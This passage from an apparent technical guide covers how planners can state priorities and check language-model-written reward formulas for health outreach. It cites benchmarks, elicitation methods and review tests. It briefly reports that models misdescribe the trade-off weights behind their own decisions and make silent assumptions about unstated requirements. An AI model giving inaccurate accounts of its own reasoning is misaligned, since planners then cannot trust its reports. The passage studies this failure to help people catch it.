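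A second run of the same prompt shows how well an error can hide. The model chose between two candidates and picked this one:

R = s × (1 + 5 × aged 10–20 + 4 × aged 21–30 + 3 × speaks Gujarati + 2 × family's phone)

Most of the extra weight goes to young women, and none goes to women who use their husband's phone. Yet women without their own phone accounted for 66.2% of engaged weeks under this formula and 65.3% under the other candidate, so the summary gave little reason to reject this one. Gujarati speakers accounted for none of the engaged weeks in that simulation, so their bonus had no visible effect, but it could matter a great deal if the programme expanded into Gujarat.

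Low precision can also be a false alarm. One prompt was to favour women "who do not own their own phone", a clearly stated priority. Average precision was 0.11 but the outcome score was 0.97, most likely because the model often wrote "not the woman's own phone" where the reference has "husband's phone or family's phone". The two conditions select the same women but share no features. Someone has to read the formula to tell this case from the previous one.

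Language models can also choose the right features but combine them wrongly. For the 12 prompts that involved several features, Behari and colleagues took the formulas that included every feature in the reference and checked how well they reproduced its logic. Recall ranged from 0.62 to 0.90, depending on the prompt.

Both the outcome score and the feature counts treat the reference formula as correct. Behari and colleagues worked with ARMMAN to make the prompts realistic, but they wrote the reference translations themselves, and some are debatable. For a prompt about the bottom 12.5% of the income distribution, the reference formula rewards women in the 0–5,000 income bracket but leaves out women with no income. A model that included women with no income would have scored lower on precision, even though its reading of the prompt seems better.

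The references also all use the same two weights, 0.1 for everyone and 2 for the favoured group. The sample prompt that Behari and colleagues print gives the language model a worked example with exactly those weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can choose a sensible weight unaided.

A model newer than Gemini Pro would probably handle most of these prompts better, but greater ability would not settle what "technical challenges" means, because the sentence could refer to several groups of women.

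### Code that runs and code that is right

Larger tests exist for optimization models in general. In these tests, a language model reads a word problem, writes the objective and constraints, and turns them into solver code. The usual measure is execution accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the solver's optimal value matches the value in the answer key (*OptSkills*, 2026).

Two test sets come up repeatedly. NL4OPT contains textbook-style word problems from a 2022 competition, and IndustryOR contains 100 practical problems from several industries, at three levels of difficulty. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, cite a drop in accuracy from roughly 85% on textbook problems to 38% on industrial ones. The figures come from *ORLM* (2024), which trained open models specifically for optimization modeling, and *ORPilot* (2026)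 lists the exact values.

Other results show a similar drop, though the numbers vary a lot for nominally the same system. The table adds LLMOPT, another specialized system. It includes LLMOPT's best reported results from *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), and a separate comparison from *OR-R1* (2025).

| System | Figures from | NL4OPT | IndustryOR |
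|---|---|---|---|
| ORLM | *ORPilot* | 85.7% | 38.0% |
| ORLM | *OR-R1* | 86.9% | 32.0% |
| LLMOPT | Peran and colleagues | 97.3% | 57% |
| LLMOPT, 14-billion-parameter version | *OR-R1* | 80.3% | 29.0% |

Errors in the answer keys may explain part of the drop. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) had to correct questions and answers in both sets before using them. Peran and colleagues cite estimates that between 15% and 54% of benchmark annotations contain errors, with IndustryOR the highest. If 54 of its 100 answers were wrong, a flawless system would score about 46%. The industrial figures are therefore poor estimates of how often a model fails, even if the problems are harder.

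Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *ReLoop*. They built 190 retail problems in which several requirements interact, and checked the solutions by hand. For one model, which Peran and colleagues identify as DeepSeek-V3.2, 91.1% of the programs ran and returned a solution, but only one of the 190 (0.5%) was correct. For Claude Opus, 72.1% ran and returned a solution, and 22.6% were correct.

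A common remedy is to send the solver's error message back to the language model and ask for a correction, but according to the survey, pure coding errors make up only 21% to 31% of failures. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues tested 11 Qwen models on 2,634 problems. Letting a model run and revise its code raised average accuracy for all 11, by as much as 49 percentage points. Luo and colleagues still describe correct formulation as a challenge. Running a program can expose a crash or an impossible result, but a formula that favours the wrong women will run without causing either.

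A program written by a language model can reach the correct optimal value and still be wrong. Suppose a calling programme must give at least 10 of its 100 weekly calls to women in remote villages, and the model leaves that rule out. In a week when 12 of the 100 top-ranked women live in remote villages, the model's version returns the same list and total as the correct one. The error shows only in weeks when fewer than 10 of them do. Peran and colleagues cite an analysis in which a model matched the optimal value perfectly with only half of the required constraints.

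The newest large test, *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), checked formulations as well as final answers. It used 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks and language models of six sizes. Each model wrote its formulation in both mathematical notation and code, and an automated checker tried to prove that the two versions described the same problem. The checker succeeded for 43.2% of outputs. For the rest, it found a difference or could not establish a match. Only 25.2% of outputs both passed this check and gave the correct answer.

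For a planner, the gap between those two figures matters as much as the low match rate. In 18% of outputs, the mathematics and the code agreed but the answer was wrong. Automatic repair by Zhang and colleagues raised the match rate to 88.2%, but the share of outputs that were both matched and correct rose only to 40.2%. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer keys. Even so, planners can't assume that a clear explanation matches the code, or that one matching the code describes the right problem. The Decision-Language Model also requires a formula and an explanation in words, so a planner who approves only the explanation may be approving something different from the formula.

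These error rates do not carry over directly to reward functions. In the benchmarks, the language model writes the whole optimization problem, and many of its mistakes concern constraints. In a restless bandit, people have already fixed the budget and the transition probabilities, and the model writes only a one-line reward function, which should be easier. But *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) points out that most benchmarks assume a complete problem statement. A planner's sentence is rarely complete, and a model that doesn't ask about the gaps has to guess. The models named in these tests are also mostly small or superseded, and the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

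### The preferences models bring with them

If a planner doesn't say how to weigh one group against another, the model's leanings may determine the weights. Two studies from 2026 measure such leanings, but neither asked a model to write an objective, so they are indirect evidence about what a model would put in a formula.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 150 people who had judged the fairness of their own share in an invented scenario. In it, four pirates divide ten items, which each pirate values differently. Each person answered ten questions under one of five conditions, which varied how much they knew about the others and whether they were asked "is your share acceptable?" or "would you like to swap?". Each model answered all of these questions, about 1,500, in the same order.

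The models gave the same answer as the matched person between 55% and 67% of the time. Newer and larger models did not match people's answers more often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, matched them 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

Most models applied a stricter standard than people did when judging whether a share was acceptable. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own, and proportional if each of the four people gets at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation. Models accepted envy-free shares more readily than people did, and other shares less readily. When shown how all the items had been divided, people accepted 86% of a set of proportional or nearly proportional shares,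 while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%.

Small changes to the question also changed the models' answers, sometimes in the opposite direction from people's. When the question changed from whether a share was acceptable to whether to swap it, people treated their share as fair 31% of the time, down from 73%, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 46% of the time, up from 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that a deployed system picks up a standard of fairness from how someone poses the decision, even if nobody chose that standard. They also trained two smaller models on the human answers, but the gains were uneven, and one model improved mainly by repeating the most common answer.

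A strict standard of envy-freeness is awkward for a health programme, because no list can be envy-free when 1,000 women would all like one of 100 calls. A model that leans towards this standard might weaken a priority that the planner wanted to be strong, but nobody has tested this. The study leaves out need and merit, which are central to health priorities, and its participants came mostly from the United States and Canada. It supports the claim that models' judgments differ from people's and depend on wording, but we can't use it to predict which women a model would favour.

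In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each patient, they asked the models for the probability of the condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which penalties would best explain the decisions.

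In the simpler case where the model can't defer, if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to diagnose the condition whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A model that starts diagnosing at 20% therefore behaves as if it were using that ratio, whether or not anyone specified one.

The inferred weights on missed cases and false alarms accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models directly which weights they were using, the answers accounted for only 24% to 58%. The models tended to overstate how much more weight they gave to missed cases than to false alarms. So asking a model what trade-off it made is an unreliable way to discover an unstated assumption.

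Telling the models which costs to use helped, but not reliably. Their decisions usually moved towards the requested trade-off, but many fell short or overshot. GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings when its reasoning was set to high and 25% when it was set to minimal. DeepSeek-R1's did so most often. Giving a model the probability that a patient was ill also changed its apparent trade-off, making it less likely to defer, although the probability contained no instruction about costs.

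Stating trade-offs in ordinary language, as the research on emergency triage advises, is better than leaving them to the model, but someone still has to check that the model followed them. A written formula is safer in this respect than a direct decision by a language model, because the weights are visible in the code. A planner doesn't have to infer them from hundreds of decisions or trust the model's account of them.

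### Types of translation error

Li and Hai design their tests around a standard set of mistakes in optimization models. These include leaving out a constraint or reversing it, dropping a term from the objective, attaching a number to the wrong item, and maximizing something that should be minimized. The survey by Peran and colleagues ranks missing or incorrect constraints as the most common formulation errors, followed by wrong variable types, misread numbers and wrong objectives. In one-line reward functions, where the constraints are already fixed, evidence from the Decision-Language Model suggests that errors are more likely to be in who gets priority and how much.

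Some differences between formulas are harmless. Multiplying an entire objective by ten leaves the best allocation unchanged, as Li and Hai prove, so a reviewer should compare the ratios between weights and ignore their absolute size. The following errors can change who gets help:

- Wrong group: the planner asks for women who have trouble reaching a phone, and the formula favours women under 31.
- Wrong cut-off: the planner means mothers over 35, and the formula starts at 31 because the records use ten-year age bands.
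- "And" for "or": the planner wants extra visits for patients who are frail or live alone, and the formula rewards only those who are both.
- Wrong size of weight: the planner wants rural clinics to win close calls, and the formula counts each rural patient ten times.
- Reversed direction: a low kidney-function reading means a sicker patient, and the formula adds points as the reading rises.
- Dropped constraint: the planner reserves 40 calls a week for low-income women, and the optimizer never receives that rule.
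- Invented default: the planner says nothing about women whose age is missing from the records, and the formula treats them all as young.

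## Stating a priority so that it can be checked

Every later check compares the formula, or the list it produces, with what the planner wanted, so someone has to record what the planner wanted separately from the formula. Suppose a planner types "prioritize low-income and older mothers", reads the model's explanation that women with both traits get five times the weight, and approves it. When a reviewer later checks the formula, the only detailed description on file will be the model's explanation. Agreement between the formula and the explanation proves little, because the same model wrote both.

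In their simulations, Behari and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a reference formula that the language model never saw. A live programme has no such formula, and if it did, it would not need the language model. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting errors in optimization models, includes in its catalogue a model with all the right terms but weights that do not express the stated priorities. Nobody can find that error by reading the formula alone, because any set of weights makes a valid formula.

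The planner should also write the record before seeing a formula. After seeing one, the planner could easily mistake a reasonable-looking interpretation for what they originally meant.

### When a statement is complete

*Ask Before You Optimize* gives a test for whether a description is ready to become a formula. Take a statement P and consider every plausible way, c, of filling its gaps. Each completed version leads to a formulation φ(P, c), which consists of an objective, constraints and the decisions open to the optimizer. The statement is complete if every plausible completion leads to the same formulation:

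|{φ(P, c) : c is plausible}| = 1

"The factory has 15,000 production hours available" clearly sets a limit on hours. "Demand is 1,000 units" is ambiguous, because the factory might have to meet demand exactly or might be allowed to deliver some units late, and those are different problems. "Prioritize low-income and older mothers" is also ambiguous, because it could mean mothers who are both low-income and older or mothers in either group, and each reading gives a different formula.

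The test checks the structure of a formulation, so it could miss an unspecified weight, which may be the most important gap in a health programme. Treating every difference in weight as a failure would be too strict, since no statement could settle every small difference, such as 1.20 versus 1.21. A workable compromise is to ask whether two ways of completing the statement could produce different allocations. In the invented programme, calls move only once the weight for women with both traits passes 3, so the planner has to say whether the weight is above or below 3 but doesn't need to be more precise until the budget or the gains change.

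### How well models find the gaps

The same paper introduces OR-Clarify, a benchmark of 100 incomplete optimization problems. Its creators split complete problem descriptions into single facts, set aside those that the remaining text already implied, and randomly hid about half of the other eligible facts. This produced 178 hidden requirements, with one to five per problem. They rated 75 as blocking (for example, whether the courier must return to the depot), 83 as substantive and 20 as secondary.

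A language model reads the incomplete description and questions a simulated user, which has the hidden facts but answers only what it is asked. The model gets credit for a requirement only if it raises the point before it says it is ready to write the formula. Treating an answer as settled without checking counts as a silent assumption. For example, the model makes a silent assumption if it states that every route ends at the depot without having asked, but not if it lists the question as unresolved.

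The best of four models, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered every blocking and substantive requirement in 58.3% of runs. It still made more than 0.4 silent assumptions per run.

InterOPT, the paper's proposed method, separates finding gaps from asking about them. In each turn, the model looks for gaps in six areas: objectives and trade-offs, the scope of the decision, constraints, time limits, relationships between the things involved, and whether each rule is firm or flexible. It adds at most three gaps to a running list. It then drafts three questions, each tied to an open item on the list, and picks the one most likely to change the formulation. The model can stop at any point, even with items still open.

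The table compares InterOPT with the alternatives, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro. ReadyGate adds a reviewer that can prevent the model from stopping. The other three are adaptations of earlier systems: ORPilot is built around an interview, GATE around a search for informative questions, and Let's T-P-P around a structured conversation.

| Style of question | Method | Runs recovering all blocking and substantive requirements | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
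|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No added method | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open | ReadyGate | 49.4% | 0.42 | 5.6 |
| Open | Let's T-P-P | 48.9% | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open | GATE | 56.0% | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| Open | ORPilot | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Multiple choice | Three options only | 44.7% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | Three options plus free text | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
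| Multiple choice | ReadyGate | 51.7% | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT did best, though it asked about four times as many questions as the basic version. With open questions, the ORPilot interview recovered more than InterOPT and left fewer than half as many silent assumptions. InterOPT's main weakness with open questions was stopping too soon, which it did in 203 of 500 runs. Removing its second stage and using the gap search to determine when to stop reduced silent assumptions to 0.25 per run but required 9.5 questions. Ten questions are a small burden for a planner setting a policy that will run for months.

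Multiple-choice questions can leave out the right answer. In the version that also allowed free text, the simulated user wrote its own answer 132 times out of 1,129 because none of the model's three options was right. Without a way to reject all three, a planner would have had to pick a wrong answer about one time in nine.

The simulated user also has an answer to every question, whereas a real planner may never have thought about some of them. In those cases, asking the question reveals a decision that someone still has to make.

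### Why models don't ask

Models often answer ambiguous questions without mentioning the ambiguity, even when they can detect it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models caught 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When asked only to answer, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

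Newer models still ask for clarification too rarely. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the questions to three AI research agents. When all the important details were missing, the agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs. When only the scope (such as the period, place or population) was missing, it asked in less than 2%. Scope was also what real users most often left out of their first attempt. In a planner's sentence, scope covers which women are included and for how long.

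Missing restrictions are harder to notice afterwards than missing goals. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and agent software on 48 computer tasks, leaving out different parts of the instructions. Without the goal, the agents completed 13.8% of tasks, down from 77.0% with full instructions. Without the restrictions, they completed 77.5%, but every completed run broke at least one restriction. The test is harsh, because no agent can be expected to follow a rule it hasn't seen, and the tasks offered tools that broke the rules. Still, if an objective doesn't specify who must not lose out, an optimizer will also return a list that looks finished.

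Su and Cardie's results suggest a precaution. Before requesting a formula, the planner can ask the model, as a separate task, to list everything in the statement that can be read in more than one way. Ruling out false alarms will take a few minutes.

### Tracing the numbers

A reviewer can also check where each number in a formula came from. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) automates this check. A language model turns a description into code, and a program compares every number in the code with the user's text. For each number the model guessed, the system tries other values to see how much the solution changes. It then asks the user for the true value, replaces the guess and solves the problem again.

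Sadeghi and colleagues hid important numbers in 1,723 problems from seven sets. Using only the model's guesses for those numbers, the system reached the correct optimal value in 6% to 34% of problems, depending on the set. When it could ask questions, it reached the correct value in 27% to 88%, after an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem. The simulated user always supplied the exact value, so results with real people would probably be worse. Choosing questions by their effect on the solution made almost no difference, but the quality of the first translation mattered a lot. On one set, a weaker translation model cut the success rate from 87.6% to 44.4%, because correcting the numbers doesn't fix a formula with the wrong structure.

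The tracing step works just as well by hand on a one-line reward function. In R = s × (1 + 4 × low-income × older), the 4 doesn't correspond to anything in the planner's sentence. Asking the planner for "the right coefficient" is unlikely to help, so the question needs to be worded so that someone without mathematical training can answer it.

### What to write down

With a fixed form, the planner does not have to rely on the model to ask the right questions. The form below has seven fields, filled in for "prioritize low-income and older mothers slightly" in the invented programme. The entries show the detail required, and another planner could reasonably write different ones.

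| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who is in the group, and at what cut-off | Household income under 10,000 rupees a month, including none; or aged 35 or over at registration. Either is enough. If age or income is missing, a health worker asks; until then the woman is outside the group. |
| What counts as benefit | She listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in a week when she would not have done so without the call. |
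| How much more the group should get | At least 10 of the 100 calls to low-income women and at least 10 to older women. Otherwise everyone counts equally. |
| What the programme may give up for it | Up to 3 of the 30 extra engaged women that equal weights would achieve. |
| Who must not lose | Every woman keeps the voice messages and can still request a call. Women who share a phone get no fewer calls than now. |
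| Over what period | Count engagement over the next 12 weeks, then review the priority. |
| Who has authority to decide | The programme director, after consulting the health workers who make the calls. Signed and dated before anyone writes a formula. |

A number replaces "slightly" here because a language model may not interpret the word as the planner would. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of time that architects spend on innovation, using ten different words for the size of the increase. When the instruction gave no current share, the model chose 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and typically 45% for "moderately". When the instruction gave a current share of 75%, all ten words typically led to 80%. The model followed exact numbers correctly. The study tested one small model on an artificial task, but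 Behari and colleagues also describe their model's search for weights as moving in multiples, often of ten, which leaves little room for slight changes.

The example states the priority in calls, but the planner could have said that engaging a low-income or older woman should count 1.25 times as much. That is a fair reading of "slightly", but it would not change who gets a call in the invented programme. A call to a woman who is older but not low-income would score 0.20 × 1.25 = 0.25, still below the 0.30 for a woman with neither trait. She would get a call only if the weight were above 1.5, and a woman who is low-income but not older would get one only if it were above 2. So the planner has to decide whether "slightly" describes a weight or a guaranteed number of calls.

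Even this completed form fails the completeness test, because it does not say whether a call to a woman who is both low-income and older counts towards both minimums. If it does, the optimizer meets both with the smallest loss of engaged women by making 10 calls to women who have both traits, and women with only one trait get none. If it counts towards only one, 10 calls go to women who are only low-income, 10 go to women who are only older, and women with both traits get none. The programme loses 2 engaged women under one reading and 2.5 under the other. Both losses are within the limit of 3, so the limit rules out neither reading and the planner has to add a sentence saying which is meant.

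### Putting a number on a preference

When the planner does want a weight, three established methods can produce one from questions about concrete outcomes.

Swing weighting asks how much specific improvements are worth relative to one another. For the calling programme, leaving aside women with both traits, the question might be:

> Which of these three possible improvements matters most to you: 40 more low-income women listening, 20 more older women listening, or 40 more women listening who are neither low-income nor older? If that one gets 100 points, how many would you give each of the other two?

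Suppose the planner gives 100 points to the low-income women, 50 to the older women and 80 to the rest. Dividing by the number of women in each improvement gives 2.5, 2.5 and 2 points per woman, so a woman in either priority group counts 1.25 times as much as one in neither. The division is essential because copying the raw points into the formula would put older women last.

The UK government's guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, warns against asking only how important each criterion is. Safety may matter a lot to someone buying a family car, but if all the available cars are about equally safe, it should carry little weight in the choice. The American lung exercise compared goals in general terms, which may be one reason it did not reveal the problem with the blood-type points.

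A person trade-off asks for a number of people:

> Programme A gets 10 low-income mothers to start listening again. Programme B does the same for mothers who are neither low-income nor older. How many mothers would B have to get listening again for the two programmes to be equally good?

If the planner says 12, a low-income mother counts 12/10 = 1.2 times as much. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* used questions of this form to compare large health gains for a few people with small gains for many. The answer depends on what the respondent imagines. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a protocol for a study comparing children with adults, asks people to imagine advising a health decision-maker and lists considerations they may bring in unprompted, such as effects on family members and productivity. The calling question should therefore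 state that the mothers are otherwise alike.

A discrete choice experiment has people choose between two options, over and over:

> You have one call left, and two mothers have stopped listening. A call would raise the low-income mother's chance of listening next week by 15 percentage points and the other mother's by 20. They are otherwise alike. Which mother do you call?

Choosing the low-income mother implies a weight above 20/15, or about 1.33, and choosing the other mother implies a weight below that. One answer gives only an upper or lower limit on the weight, so researchers ask about many pairs with varied details and fit a statistical model to the choices. Nicolet, van Asselt and colleagues did this in *Value judgment of new medical treatments* (2020), in which 1,253 members of the Dutch public and 1,389 patients chose between hypothetical patients receiving a new treatment. The fitted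 model must have the same form as the objective. Many such models add up points for each trait, and those points can't serve as weights in a formula that multiplies a woman's weight by her gain.

Discrete choice questions become tiring when there are many criteria. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* describes a project that used them for a short core list of criteria and swing weighting for the full list. A planner with two priority groups could complete any of the three methods in an afternoon.

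The evidence for having a language model answer in the planner's place is discouraging, although doing so would be even quicker. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) tested models playing different roles in hospital planning. In the emergency-department task, knowing how the outcomes differed helped to predict the models' choices, beyond knowing the order of the options, in only two of six combinations of model and role.

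### How exact the answers can be

People's answers depend on how the question is worded. According to the systematic review *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, people regard cancer as special and deserving of priority, but results are inconsistent when people are shown what other patients would give up. A planner who has only completed the sentence "we should prioritize..." has not had to consider that trade-off, which is why the form includes a question about what the programme may give up.

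The choice of method matters too. *Trading people versus trading time* found that respondents were more likely to think about society as a whole when trading off groups of patients than when trading years of life. They were also more likely to bring in principles such as equal access when lives were at stake in the questions about groups.

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the 82 participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, but 86% to 88% of the time on three contested cases.

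*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to settle on fewer considerations over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people, while explaining their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. That kind of change looks like the result of thinking, and a planner who does the same should be free to revise the record, with a date and a reason.

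Participants in the two repeated surveys were recruited online and judged invented patients, and health planners may answer more consistently. But if a planner gives their usual answer to a close case 86% of the time, and otherwise varies at random, two answers on different days will agree only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Even a formula that always gave the planner's usual answer would disagree with 14% of the planner's answers. It is therefore reasonable to require near-perfect agreement on clear cases but not on close ones.

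A planner should therefore record a weight as a range, preferably using more than one method and on more than one day. Suppose the three questions above produced 1.25, 1.2 and "below 1.33", and the planner writes down 1.2 to 1.33. That range is precise enough for the invented programme, because no calls move until the weight for older women passes 1.5. If a call raised an older woman's chance of listening by 0.23 instead of 0.20, the threshold would drop to about 1.30, which is inside the range. The planner's answers would then be too imprecise to determine who should get the 100 calls, and the planner would have to look at the two lists and choose.

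## Reviewing and testing the formula

Once the priority is written down, a reviewer can check the formula against it before running the optimizer on anyone's records. Reading the formula takes only people and a spreadsheet, so it makes sense to do that first and run the automated tests after the obvious mistakes are fixed.

### Reading the formula term by term

Suppose the planner has settled on weights instead of guaranteed calls. An engaged woman is to count 1.25 times as much if her household income is under 10,000 rupees a month, including none, or if she was 35 or over at registration. Having both traits earns nothing extra. A language model returns this formula:

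R = s × (1 + 0.25 × earns 1 to 9,999 + 0.25 × aged 31 or over)

The reviewer puts the same six questions to every term.

| Check | Question | Finding here |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Does the column measure what the planner named? | No. It holds the woman's own earnings, and the planner asked for household income. |
| Cut-off | Does the group start and stop in the right place? | No. The age cut-off is 31 instead of 35, and women with no income are outside the group. |
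| Sign | Does the trait move points in the intended direction? | Yes. Both bonuses raise a woman's weight. |
| Unit | Do the column and the planner's figure use the same unit? | Yes. Both are in rupees a month. |
| Size | Is the ratio between weights right? | Yes, for a woman with one trait. |
| Combination | Do the terms add, multiply or exclude each other as intended? | No. A woman with both traits gets two bonuses. |

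The formula runs, and at a glance it looks like what the planner asked for. It has four faults.

The last check is easier if the reviewer works out the points for each type of woman. The phone list depends on the points she earns when engaged minus the points she earns when not engaged. Here the difference is 1 for a woman with neither trait, 1.25 for a woman with one, and 1.5 for a woman with both, for whom the planner wanted 1.25. The same subtraction shows when a bonus has no effect, as in R = s + 3 × older. A formula with ten yes-or-no features has at most 1,024 combinations, so a spreadsheet can list them all.

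Checking a formula term by term can catch many errors that an overall review misses. Zhang and colleagues had a language model review 1,452 optimization models under two instructions. One asked for an overall judgment, and the other told the reviewer to go through every constraint, variable and objective term and quote the sentence behind it. Of the 576 optimization models with wrong answers, the overall review flagged 11 and the term-by-term review flagged 410. The term-by-term review also flagged 373 of the 876 with right answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since an optimization model can reach the right answer with a wrong formula. People may not behave like the language model in this test, but it is easy to give them the same instruction.

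That instruction also told the reviewer to list every requirement that no term implements. The reviewer therefore has to check each requirement in the planner's record against the formula, as well as each term against the record, because checking only the terms would not reveal a missing one.

*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026), a paper on supply planning, adds two useful checks. The first looks for cost figures that appear in the data but nowhere in the code, and the second looks for costs attached to fixed data instead of to something the optimizer can change. The second fault is like giving a bonus for being older whether or not a woman listens. In 40 test scenarios, the full system raised the share of models with the right objective value from 66% to 93%. That gain can't all be attributed to the checklist, because the system also ran each model against a trusted counterpart, which a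 health programme is unlikely to have.

A reviewer who knows what the formula is for can miss an error when reading it, for example by seeing "aged 31 or over", thinking "older", and moving on.

### Translating the formula back into words

The remedy is a colleague who has never seen the planner's statement. This person gets the formula and a description of each data column, and writes down who counts for more, by how much and from what cut-off. For the formula above, a good answer would be:

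> A woman who earns something, but less than 10,000 rupees a month, counts 25% more. So does any woman over 30. A woman who meets both conditions counts 50% more. A woman with no earnings gets no income bonus.

The final sentence would make most planners stop. But the colleague has to give numbers and edge cases, because "slightly favours low-income and older women" would describe both this formula and the correct one.

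*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the idea. One language model sees only the finished optimization model and describes its structure, and another compares that description with the structure of the original problem. In parallel, the system puts the solution into words and checks it for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the system averaged 64.3% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% when the same model answered directly. On the industrial problems, removing the back-translation cut accuracy from 45% to 29%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused.

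Liu and colleagues tested the reviewers on 30 correct models and 270 with random deletions or changes, and reported precision between 83% and 93%. The structural reviewer had an advantage in this test because it compared each model with a structure people had prepared by hand.

A later test by Zhang and colleagues gave worse results. They ran the structural check on pairs of a mathematical model and the program meant to implement it. It flagged 87% of the pairs that didn't match and 58% of the pairs that did. The 58% figure overstates the false alarms, because about 42% of the matching pairs gave wrong answers and may have deserved a flag. Repairs based on the whole system's comments fixed 2,139 answers and broke 511 correct ones. In one case the reviewing model rejected a correct assignment with a total cost of 34 and proposed an alternative whose total it also calculated as 34, though it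 was actually 37.

Back-translation can't find a fault in the planner's record, since a formula that reproduces a vague sentence will match it. It also depends on accurate column descriptions. If someone has labelled a woman's own earnings as "household income", the colleague will repeat the label and the two versions will agree.

### Comparing independent translations

Next, two or three translators, ideally a person and language models from different companies, each write a formula from the planner's record without seeing the first formula or each other's work. The reviewer runs all the formulas on the same small set of invented women and compares the lists. If the lists differ because the record allows two readings, the planner adds a sentence to the record.

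The check has to compare lists, because totals can hide differences, as they did for the two readings of "low-income and older". Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on a larger scale by making small edits to optimization models. They proved that 10,781 of the edits changed the optimization problem, and comparing optimal values missed 44% of these.

Testing the formula on one set of invented women isn't enough either. The planner's rule gives women with both traits a weight of 1.25, and a formula might differ only in giving them 1.5. In the invented programme, a call raises these women's chance of listening by 0.10, so they score 0.125 under the rule and 0.15 under the formula. Both scores are far below the 0.30 for women with neither trait, so the two lists are identical. If a call raised the chance for women with both traits by 0.22, their scores would be 0.275 and 0.33, and the formula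 would move 50 calls to them. A reviewer should therefore vary the gains from a call as well as the women.

Agreement among similar translators is weaker evidence than it appears. Li and Hai had one small model translate each textbook problem eight times. The most common answer was right 39.3% of the time, barely better than the 35.1% for a single attempt. On about half the problems, none of the eight answers was right, and on another 11%, a correct answer existed but wasn't the most common. Disagreements are worth investigating, but they shouldn't be settled by choosing the most common answer.

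Work on engineering software supports separating the roles. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which AI agents submitted wrong code after checking it themselves. In 28.5% of these runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code. When one agent wrote the code and another wrote the tests, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed reached 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any single-agent setup. The experiment was exploratory and covered only 17 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

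### Tests that need no correct answer

The falsification battery that Li and Hai published in July 2026 relies on mathematics, whereas the checks described so far rely on somebody's judgment of what the formula should be. Every number in a planning problem has a role, such as a limit, a requirement or a cost, and the role restricts how the best result can change when the number changes. If a programme can make up to 110 calls instead of 100, every plan that was possible before is still possible, so the best plan can't get worse. If a model's result does get worse, reviewers can be sure the model is wrong without knowing the right answer.

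The main tests are:

- Direction: more of a resource must not worsen the result, and a higher requirement or cost must not improve it.
- Diminishing returns: if the plan can use fractions, each extra unit of a resource must help no more than the one before.
- Crushing: cutting an essential resource to zero, or raising a requirement out of reach, must leave no valid plan.
- Pricing out: making an activity ruinously expensive must give the same result as deleting it.
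- Zero demand: with every requirement set to zero, the cheapest plan must cost exactly nothing.
- Exchange: if two clinics play the same part in the problem, swapping all their numbers must leave the best result unchanged.

The battery runs each test only when its conditions hold. For example, the crushing test applies only where a trusted description of the problem shows that no plan should survive, because a programme may manage without one particular resource. Failing a test proves that the model has a fault, provided the reviewer has identified the roles correctly, but a model can pass every test and still be wrong.

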